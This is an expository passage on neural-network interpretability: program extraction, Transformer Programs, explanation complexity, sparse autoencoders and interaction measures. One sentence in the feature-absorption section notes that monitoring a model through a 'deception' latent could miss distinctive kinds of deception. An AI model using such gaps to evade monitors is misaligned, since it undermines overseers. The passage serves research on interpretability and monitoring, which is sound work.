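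Some real relationships have jumps. If the city taxed overnight stays only within five kilometres of the centre, a threshold there would describe prices better than a straight line. Where the true relationship is smooth, though, a discrete model needs more states to make its jumps smaller. Suppose a decision tree with a fixed price at the end of each path has to match the price equation to within five dollars, for flats with zero to four bedrooms and up to ten kilometres from the centre. Each path can cover only one number of bedrooms and at most two kilometres, so the tree needs 25 paths. To match the equation to within one dollar, it needs 125, while the equation has three parameters.

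### Automata and programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a list of activations, called its hidden state, after each symbol it reads. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. The method starts with a separate state for each input sequence, which is the hidden state the network reaches after reading it. It then merges the states of sequences that lead to the same hidden state, because the network will respond identically to whatever comes next. An automaton for parity needs only two states, odd and even.

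Other methods cluster hidden states that are close together. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to networks with very large or infinite sets of input symbols, such as lists of decimal numbers.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) moved from extracting automata to extracting Python programs from recurrent networks. Their method searches for a small network that does a task without errors, then rewrites its parameters in a simpler form that computes the same thing. It clusters the hidden states, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and looks for short formulas that reproduce the resulting tables. In a network that added binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. The extracted program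 adds column by column and carries, much as people do on paper. They used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not have shown.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, all on lists of 10 or 20 numbers. Michaud and colleagues had removed tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, so the networks had learned the other 30 but the extraction failed. In some cases, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong numbers into the table, and no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities and did not behave like an automaton.

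### Networks trained to be discrete

Researchers can also train a network to use discrete states from the start, or retrain an existing one to do so. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) retrained Transformers with a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. At each chosen point in the network, the activation vector was replaced with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction. Each code is therefore either on or off, whereas an ordinary activation can be slightly on.

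They tested this on sequences generated by an automaton with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The original network produced valid steps 96.8 per cent of the time. Adding codebooks only to its attention layers barely lowered this figure. Adding them to its other layers too, with only one active code in each, lowered it to 63.7 per cent. Using four active codes out of about 2,000 raised it to 76.3 per cent, and using 128 out of about 20,000 raised it to 95.8 per cent. Even four codes chosen from 2,000 allow more than 600 billion combinations, which is too many to list, though a reader can still study the codes one at a time.

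The clearest evidence that codes are readable comes from the network with one active code, which was also the least accurate. Its codes picked out particular states of the automaton with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced its codes with those for another state, the network's predictions changed to fit that state. They also retrained a language model with 410 million parameters, using eight active codes per attention head. Its accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) fell from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, which is about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

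Friedman and colleagues trained small Transformers that a computer can translate exactly into Python. In these Transformer Programs, each piece of information has its own named variable. An attention head reads particular variables, uses a learned rule to choose a position in the sequence, and copies a value from there. Other parts of the network act as look-up tables or count matching symbols. Training requires small adjustments, which discrete choices don't allow, so the model starts with mixtures of the options and training gradually sharpens each mixture into a single choice.

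On sequences of at most 8 or 16 symbols, the programs reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing, but only 75.7 per cent on ranking symbols by frequency. Standard Transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, but the programs beat a standard Transformer at labelling names in news articles, scoring 76.1 against 70.5. Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the training method, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training did not find.

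The translation into Python is faithful by construction, but the program is not necessarily easy to follow. One sorting program had about 300 lines and used various rules of thumb. For example, one attention head checked for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues concede that the learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

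### Checking the programs

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) re-examined these programs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, counting an answer as correct only if every symbol in it was right. The best program for ranking by frequency got 83 per cent of the symbols right but only 16 per cent of the complete answers.

Another program labelled each number in a list with how often it occurred. It made no mistakes on the test sample, but when given a list of seven 4s, it output a count of six. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because no example in its training data had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. They then ran each model on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and found no errors.

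This is the best argument for discreteness in these experiments, because the researchers could find an error, trace its cause and check every case after fixing it. Checking every case depends on the inputs being short, because each additional position multiplies the number of lists by six. On a related task, a program that used logic to search for errors took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

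Lee and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model can lose when single choices replace its mixtures. Partway through training, one model for addition gave the right answer 90.5 per cent of the time while it could still use mixtures. The program they extracted from it then got all the digits right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

The Transformer Programs for ranking symbols by frequency have more than 2,000 lines each. Lee and colleagues studied two such programs and could explain individual errors, but could not work out the whole method by which either one ranks symbols. For example, given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1, even though it had correctly counted four 4s. The last step of a Transformer Program is still a weighted sum with real-valued weights. For the second place in the answer, the rest of the program contributed 15.89 points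 to 3 and 15.80 to 4, but the count subtracted 8.58 points from 3 and only 1.45 from 4, so 4 had the higher total.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the connections discrete but lets the variables take continuous values. In its Discrete Transformer, an attention head copies a number from one position, and small networks each combine a few numbers, usually two. A search program then looks for a formula that fits each small network's inputs and outputs. The paper reports results comparable to those of Michaud and colleagues on the discrete tasks that both attempted, and also extracts programs for tasks with continuous intermediate values. However, a formula fitted to samples may be wrong for other inputs. Transformer Programs avoid this risk because their translation is exact.

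### Code that nobody can read

Participants in an online debate about AI compared a neural network that classifies images using 100 million weights with a program that does so in five million lines of Python, with a million meaningless variable names. One thought the program would be only slightly easier to understand. Another replied that code is a discrete structure, so people can prove things about it, or rewrite it in a more readable form without changing what it does. The first answered that this would make the program less inscrutable but still inscrutable, because recognising images is complicated however one writes it down.

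Both have a point. The proof about binary addition shows that exact steps can let people prove what a program does without finding good names for its variables. But the proof also needed a complete specification, "this program adds two numbers," and nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a cat.

Rewriting can help a great deal when there is a short algorithm to find. Michaud and colleagues print two correct programs, each with five variables, that their method extracted for adding up the last five numbers in a list. One stores the last five numbers and adds them. The other starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them with formulas such as −*b* + *c* + 190. Only for the readable program did the method first put the network's parameters into a simpler form. The two programs are equally discrete and almost equally long, so neither discreteness nor length explains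 why one is so much easier to understand.

### Redundant conditions

A path through a decision tree can mislead as an explanation because it may include conditions that don't affect the prediction. For a small central flat with parking, the path gives "expensive, because it is within five kilometres of the centre, has fewer than three bedrooms and has a parking space". The bedroom condition is redundant, since the tree classifies any central flat with parking as expensive, but a reader could easily conclude that an extra bedroom would make the flat cheap.

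The path for a small central flat without parking is more misleading. It gives "cheap, because it is within five kilometres of the centre, has fewer than three bedrooms and has no parking space". Being central can only make a flat expensive in this tree, but the path lists it as a reason for "cheap". Asking the questions in a different order doesn't solve the problem, because every tree for this rule has a path with a redundant condition. If the tree starts with bedrooms, for instance, the path for a large, distant flat includes its size as a reason for "cheap".

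A rule list has the opposite problem. The first rule that applies decides the answer, so a later rule can leave out conditions the reader needs to interpret it. The same predictions could come from four rules: distant flats are cheap; otherwise, large flats are expensive; otherwise, flats with parking are expensive; otherwise, flats are cheap. Nothing in the third rule is redundant, but "flats with parking are expensive" is false for distant flats. The reader has to remember which flats the earlier rules exclude, and a long list may have many such exclusions.

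### Three questions about a prediction

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model by how much work a computer needs to answer questions about them. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and three main questions:

- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the prediction?
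- What is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the others are?
- If some of the inputs are fixed, how many settings of the others give a positive prediction?

Suppose a patient has had a fall and takes sedatives, but is under 80 and sees well. The risk score is three, so the prediction is high risk. Stopping the sedatives would change the prediction, so the answer to the first question is one. The fall and the sedatives together guarantee the prediction, but neither does alone, so the smallest set that guarantees it has two inputs. If only the fall is fixed, seven of the eight settings of the other facts are high risk.

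For models this small, anyone can find the answers by trying every combination. Barceló and colleagues ask how the work grows with the model's size in the worst case. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Nobody knows such a method for the problems labelled "complete" in the table, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They consider NP the easiest of these classes, Σ₂ᵖ harder, and #P, which concerns counting, harder still. The decision diagrams in the table are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, where no path tests the same input twice. A linear classifier is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the risk score.

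| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about neural networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about decision diagrams or linear classifiers, which fits the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable. But neither decision diagrams nor linear classifiers are easier on every question. For a linear classifier, a computer can find the smallest sufficient set by ranking the inputs by their contribution to the prediction and keeping only as many of the top ones as it needs to guarantee that prediction. A decision tree has no such ranking, because the importance of one input depends on the others.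 Counting is easy for a tree, because each path covers a known number of settings that a computer can add up, but harder for a linear classifier, because very many combinations of inputs may lie just above or below the threshold.

Redundant conditions are therefore easy to remove from a tree's explanation, but the shortest explanation may be hard to find. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether a given set of conditions guarantees a decision diagram's prediction. It can therefore remove conditions from a path one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the prediction, until every remaining condition is necessary. A different order of removal might have led to a shorter explanation, and finding the shortest one is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

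For linear classifiers, small whole-number weights make counting easy again. A computer can go through the inputs one by one and record how many settings lead to each possible total. Thirty yes-or-no risk factors worth at most five points each have about a billion settings but no more than 151 totals. With weights of many digits, almost every setting could have its own total, so this method would save no work. For neural networks, counting remains #P-complete even with small whole-number weights.

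Under further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also show that the smallest-change question is harder for much deeper networks, for example those with 36 layers instead of 6. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that combine many smaller models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models that add up separate functions of their inputs.

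Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. It measures a computer's worst-case work, while most definitions refer to people. It also measures that work relative to the model's size, and the size needed to express a rule depends on the kind of model, as with parity. The rule "at least 11 of these 21 conditions hold" is a linear classifier with 21 equal weights and a threshold. As a decision tree, it has 705,432 paths, even if each path stops as soon as the answer is certain. An algorithm that is fast for a tree of that size still has to deal with all those paths, and a person could not read them.

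## Few parts

The decision tree for the rule "at least 11 of these 21 conditions hold" has 705,432 paths, but it needs at most 21 tests to reach any one prediction. Eleven conditions are enough to explain that prediction, because the answer is yes if 11 hold and no if 11 fail. Whether the tree has few parts therefore depends on whether one counts the parts in the whole system, those active on one input or those named in one explanation.

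Someone who wants to be sure that a model never does a certain thing has to examine the whole system. Someone checking a single decision needs to examine only the parts active in it, and someone who asks for a reason may be satisfied with two or three of those. Reducing one of these counts can increase another. For example, a paint shop can stock three tins and mix them for each job, or stock 200 ready-mixed colours and open only one per job.

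### Choosing a few variables

The L0 count of a list of numbers is the number of nonzero entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For the list (3, 0, −4, 0), L0 is 2 and L1 is 7. A linear model uses few variables when its weights have a low L0. Finding the best such model can be slow, because 50 variables have more than a quadrillion possible subsets. L0 also doesn't guide training, because it stays the same while a weight shrinks from 4 to 0.01 and drops only when the weight reaches zero.

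The lasso gets around this by penalising L1 instead. It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + *λ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so a weight of 0.01 costs almost nothing and there is little to gain by removing it. The lasso charges the same for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is. If a variable does not reduce the error enough to pay for itself, its weight becomes exactly zero.

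The size of a weight depends on the unit of its input, and so does the lasso's penalty on that weight. Statisticians therefore usually rescale the variables to have the same spread before they use the lasso.

Correlated variables cause a problem that rescaling cannot fix. Suppose a city's cathedral stands next to its town hall, the data include every flat's distance from both, and prices fall by five dollars per kilometre. If the two distances were identical, weights of −5 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0 and −5, or −2 and −3. All three pairs have an L1 norm of 5, so the lasso does not distinguish them. L0 rules out the last pair but does not distinguish the other two. In real data the distances would differ by a few metres, and chance differences in the sample could determine which building gets all the weight. A reader who saw only the town hall in the model might conclude that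 being near it affects prices, even if the cathedral is what attracts people to the area.

Ridge regression would give each building a weight of −2.5. That model has more parts, but its equal weights don't imply an unsupported difference between the buildings.

### Why neurons are poor units

A small linear model has few parts in total. A large neural network has many, so researchers try to find units of which only a few are active at once. (Others make the network's weights sparse, which limits the connections between units.) Neurons, which each compute one activation, are the obvious candidates. Sharkey and colleagues connect the early studies of single neurons to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the individual nerve cell is the basic unit of the nervous system. But researchers found that many neurons, both artificial and biological, are polysemantic, meaning they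 respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Attention heads have the same problem.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. An activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean either the second feature or the third, but the two neurons together show which one is present. This works only if the features seldom occur together. If all three are present at full strength, they cancel out to (0, 0), the same activations as when none is present.

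In this research, sparsity is therefore both a hypothesis about how networks store information and a proxy for interpretability. A network could store information sparsely in units that mean nothing to people, so evidence for the hypothesis would not be enough to justify the proxy.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations *x* from one place in a larger network and rewrites it as

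*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*.

Each *d* is a vector in a learned dictionary, and each *z* measures how active the corresponding latent is. The autoencoder computes each *z* as a weighted sum of the activations in *x* plus a constant, and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The vector *c* is the same for every input.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. With an L1 penalty it is

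‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ) + *αA*.

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The second is the lasso's L1 penalty, applied to the latents' activations instead of a model's weights. Only some versions need the third, for instance to bring back latents that have stopped being active. Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the *z*s small and the vectors long. Newer versions called TopK drop the L1 penalty, keep the *k* largest *z*s and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly.

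This formula uses sparsity as a proxy for interpretability and doesn't measure whether a person can understand a latent. Researchers find out what the latents mean only after training, by reading the texts that activate them or having a language model label them.

A sparse autoencoder uses more parts in total so that fewer are active at once. For a layer with 1,000 activations, most of them non-zero on any given word, it might have 32,000 latents with 50 active at a time. This makes it easier to understand what the network does with one word, but anyone who wants to know everything the layer can represent has 32 times as many units to study.

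### Feature absorption

The penalty can make a latent worse at representing the feature it seems to stand for. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs have property B (say, "starts with S"), and 2 per cent have property A (say, "is the word *short*"), which only occurs together with B. If each property has its own latent, B's is active on 10 per cent of inputs and A's on 2 per cent, for an average of 0.12 active latents per input.

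The autoencoder can use fewer active latents by adding B's direction to A's dictionary vector. A's latent then represents both properties, so B's latent can stay inactive whenever A holds. B's latent is now active on only 8 per cent of inputs and A's still on 2 per cent, an average of 0.10 active latents per input. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so this sparser arrangement has the lower loss, although B's latent is inactive on a fifth of the inputs where B holds.

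Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as A's latent takes over more of B's direction, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof does not fix the length of the dictionary vectors. With lengths fixed at 1, A's latent has to be more active to carry both properties, but full absorption still lowers the average L1 from 0.12 to about 0.108.

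They then trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned exactly one of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared. It also appeared when the rarer feature occurred alone 5 per cent of the time. In that case, the activation of the common feature's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present.

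Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using the first letters of words, because the correct letter is known for every word. They studied Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, and publicly available autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained linear probes to recognise each letter. None of the autoencoders' first-letter latents performed as well as the probes.

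One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's vector.

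Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to clearly take their place.

First letters are an unusual kind of feature, so these rates may not apply to others. But absorption can happen whenever a specific property mostly occurs together with a more general one, and many ordinary concepts are related this way. For example, every poodle is a dog, and every forged invoice is a deception. Someone who monitored a model with a "deception" latent might therefore miss the kinds of deception that were distinctive enough to have their own latents.

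The code still contains the information about the letter S, in the "short" latent, but "starts with S" no longer accurately describes the main latent. An accurate description would have to exclude *short* and any other words whose latents have absorbed the letter, so the penalty has made the code simpler by making its parts more complicated to describe.

### How sparse is too sparse?

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between sparser and more accurate codes, and compared autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this comparison can favour the wrong autoencoder.

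In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment, five features each occurred 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average, and the first was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned the features exactly. The researchers then started another autoencoder with the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training made the dictionary incorrect by mixing part of the first feature into the latents for the other four, or a negative amount of it if the correlations were negative. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless "not Harry Potter" component in this way.

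In an experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, a trained autoencoder limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore have ranked lower on reconstruction at equal sparsity.

Too much sparsity also did more damage than too little. With 18 active latents, many latents were still correct, but with five, every latent was affected. An autoencoder that started with 20 active latents and gradually decreased to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started with two and increased to 11 never fully recovered.

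Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on indirect evidence. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then tested them on more than 100 tasks that measure how well a classifier can recognise a property from a few latents. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse.

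It is less certain that a whole layer has one correct L0. The first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. The best L0 may depend on which features one wants to find.

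If the best L0 is near 200, each input activates far more latents than a person can keep in mind. An explanation would have to name a few of the active latents and leave out the rest. Training the autoencoder to activate only a few latents per input would make the explanation look complete, but each latent might then stand for a mixture of features.

### Different parts from the same network

If an autoencoder recovered the features a network really uses, training it again should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its input weights and its dictionary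 vector both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia with 160 million parameters, 42 per cent of the latents were shared between two training runs. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one autoencoder had no match in the other eight. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times as large, only 30 per cent were shared between two runs.

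Latents that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but some that appeared in only one run were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

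Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK ones, and earlier researchers had found more than 90 per cent agreement using L1 and smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. Allowing fewer active latents also increased agreement. But in the experiments with known features, allowing too few produced wrong features, so two runs might agree because the penalty leads both to the same wrong features.

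In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied several models, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. The latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how a text was written. However, groups of unstable latents from different runs often covered the same space. For example, two autoencoders can find the same plane but divide it along different axes.

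This makes the disagreement less worrying for anyone who only wants to know what information is present. It still matters to anyone who wants to treat each latent as a separate part with its own meaning, just as the choice between the cathedral and the town hall matters to anyone who reads the model's variables as causes. Similar performance does not resolve the disagreement either: the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

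Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the parts. Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the six are fewer and more basic.

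To compare real autoencoders, they took GPT-2 Small dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained. These latents could instead replace the ones they resembled. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

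Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows the latent is not a basic unit, although people find "Einstein" a perfectly good concept. Whether one latent or several is better depends on what the reader wants to explain, and on whether later parts of the network respond to Einstein in particular or to scientists in general. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

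### Readable latents in random networks

A more basic question is whether a network must have learned anything for its latents to look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They scored each latent by having a language model describe it, then testing how well the description predicted where the latent was active. As a control, they fed the trained models new random numbers in place of a word each time it appeared.

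The control scored close to chance. In the largest model, the random copies scored about as well as the trained original. The gap between the two was wider in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

Random networks can produce readable latents because they still treat the same word the same way each time. A latent that is active only on the word "cat" is easy to describe correctly, but the description doesn't show what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average score did not reflect this difference.

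*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar test to the autoencoder itself. The researchers left either its input weights or its dictionary at random values and trained the rest. Classifiers that used five latents to recognise properties scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower with these partly random autoencoders than with fully trained ones. A version whose dictionary could change only slightly from its random start reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the directions in a dictionary are ones the network itself uses.

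### Testing latents by their use

Sparsity, reconstruction and readable descriptions are all proxies, so it makes sense to test whether latents help people do something. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes several such tests from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. One uses a classifier that has learned a false association from data in which, say, all doctors are male, and measures how much of this bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are switched off. Another measures whether changing latents can alter a model's predictions about one thing without altering its predictions about related things.

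A system that scores well on a proxy for interpretability can still be less useful in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two earlier groups who found that autoencoders with a low L0 did worse on practical tasks, although a low L0 is supposed to make the latents easier to interpret. They also cite two groups who found that sparse autoencoders did worse than methods trained on labelled examples. They suspect that excessive sparsity partly explains why attempts to control a model through its latents have often worked poorly, since turning up one latent would turn up a mixture of features that never occur together in real text.

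*SynthSAEBench* (2026) checks the latents directly against known features, which it uses to generate artificial activations. Some of these features form hierarchies and some are correlated, the two conditions that cause absorption and mixing. The benchmark matches each latent to the most similar true feature, then measures how often the latent is active when the feature is absent and how often it misses the feature. The results apply to language models only as far as the models' features resemble the artificial ones.

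### Better than neurons?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that latents can be better than neurons without being a network's true units. Penalising active units relies on a crude guess about how networks are organised, and it could easily have produced only meaningless sparse patterns, but many latents correspond to things people recognise. On this view, absorption and mixing are reasons to improve the method, for example by adding constraints, rather than to go back to neurons.

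Some evidence supports sparse autoencoders. Tamkin and colleagues trained codes, which resemble latents that are either on or off, and these identified an automaton's states much more precisely than the best single neurons did. Heap and colleagues report that others, working with chess games, found autoencoders considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. Word-by-word patterns may be less useful in chess, because an important concept such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) need not be rare.

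Being better than neurons is a low standard when a researcher already knows which property to look for, because they can train a linear probe to detect it, and in the first-letter experiments the probes did better than the latents. Researchers don't have to choose properties in advance to use a sparse autoencoder, so its main advantage is in finding candidate properties nobody had thought to look for. A latent that fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover can still be a useful clue, as long as the researcher checks it by other means and doesn't treat its inactivity as proof that the property is absent.

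## Few interactions

Counting active latents, or parts of any kind, leaves out how they affect one another. If each of ten variables affects a model's output on its own, a reader has ten effects to learn. But variables can interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group could have its own effect. Twenty variables form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more.

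### Splitting a model into effects

A functional decomposition writes a model's output as a sum of pieces that each depend on one group of inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + [*f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)] + [*f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …] + … + *f*₁₂…ₙ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

The first piece is a constant. The pieces with one input are main effects, those with two are two-way interactions, and so on up to a piece that involves every input.

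The small price network gives these prices for four flats:

| | 2 km from the centre | 6 km from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| One bedroom | $70 | $40 |
| Three bedrooms | $170 | $40 |

The constant is the average price, 80 dollars. Three-bedroom flats average 105 dollars and one-bedroom flats 55, so the main effect of bedrooms is plus or minus 25. The main effect of distance is plus or minus 40. For the three-bedroom flat near the centre, the constant and the main effects add up to 80 + 25 + 40 = 145 dollars. The network's price is 170, and the 25-dollar difference is the interaction. Two more bedrooms add 100 dollars to the price near the centre and nothing far from it.

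These numbers depend on a convention. Someone could instead start from the small central flat, at 70 dollars, and say that two more bedrooms add 100, that four more kilometres subtract 30, and that doing both subtracts a further 100. The predictions are the same, but the effect of the bedrooms is now 100 dollars instead of 50. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) points out that the decomposition is unique only under additional constraints. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proves that one such constraint makes it unique. *midr* (2025) describes a method that keeps only interactions up to a chosen order, whose solution always exists but may not be unique.

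Ideally, most of the pieces are zero. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* says that people can arguably interpret a whole model only if it consists of pieces with few inputs, since they cannot picture a function of many variables. Parity of ten switches is the worst case by this standard, even though anyone who can count understands it. If all settings are equally common and the pieces are deviations from averages, as in the first way of splitting the prices, parity's only nonzero piece besides the constant involves all ten switches.

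### How many variables can people relate at once?

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested the limit directly. Thirty academic staff and graduate students looked at bar charts of made-up results, a kind of data they had experience with, and chose the wording that matched. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. If that difference also depended on whether the cake had icing, the interaction would be three-way.

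The researchers kept the number of bars and the amount of text about equal when they compared levels, for instance by setting one three-way interaction against two separate two-way interactions. So people probably didn't do worse on the harder problems just because there was more to read. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that confidence fell too, and warned that a worker in this position may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision.

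This is better evidence for limiting interactions than the rule-list experiments gave for limiting size, because the task required people to consider all the variables together. For the same reason, the result doesn't cover interactions that people can work through without doing so. *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways to reduce the load: splitting a task into steps, such as working out parity one switch at a time, and combining several variables into one, as a speedometer does with distance and time. A driver can read the speed at a glance, but the reading doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer.

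A decision tree that tests four inputs along a path can contain a four-way interaction, but the reader answers only one yes-or-no question at a time. Räz concludes that interpretability does not simply fall as the order of the interactions rises, because even fairly small trees can have high-order interactions and still, arguably, be interpretable.

### Measuring interaction

Molnar and colleagues use the decomposition to define three measures of complexity for any kind of model. The first is the number of inputs the model uses. To find it, a program replaces each input's values with others from the data and counts the inputs for which any prediction changes. The second, main effect complexity, is the average number of parameters needed to approximate an input's main effect with straight segments, giving more weight to inputs with larger effects.

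The third measure, interaction strength, compares the model with the sum of its constant and main effects. It is

(average squared difference between the model and that sum) / (variance of the model's predictions).

This is 0 for a model without interactions and 625/2,850, or about 0.22, for the four flats. It is 1 for parity because the main effects explain nothing.

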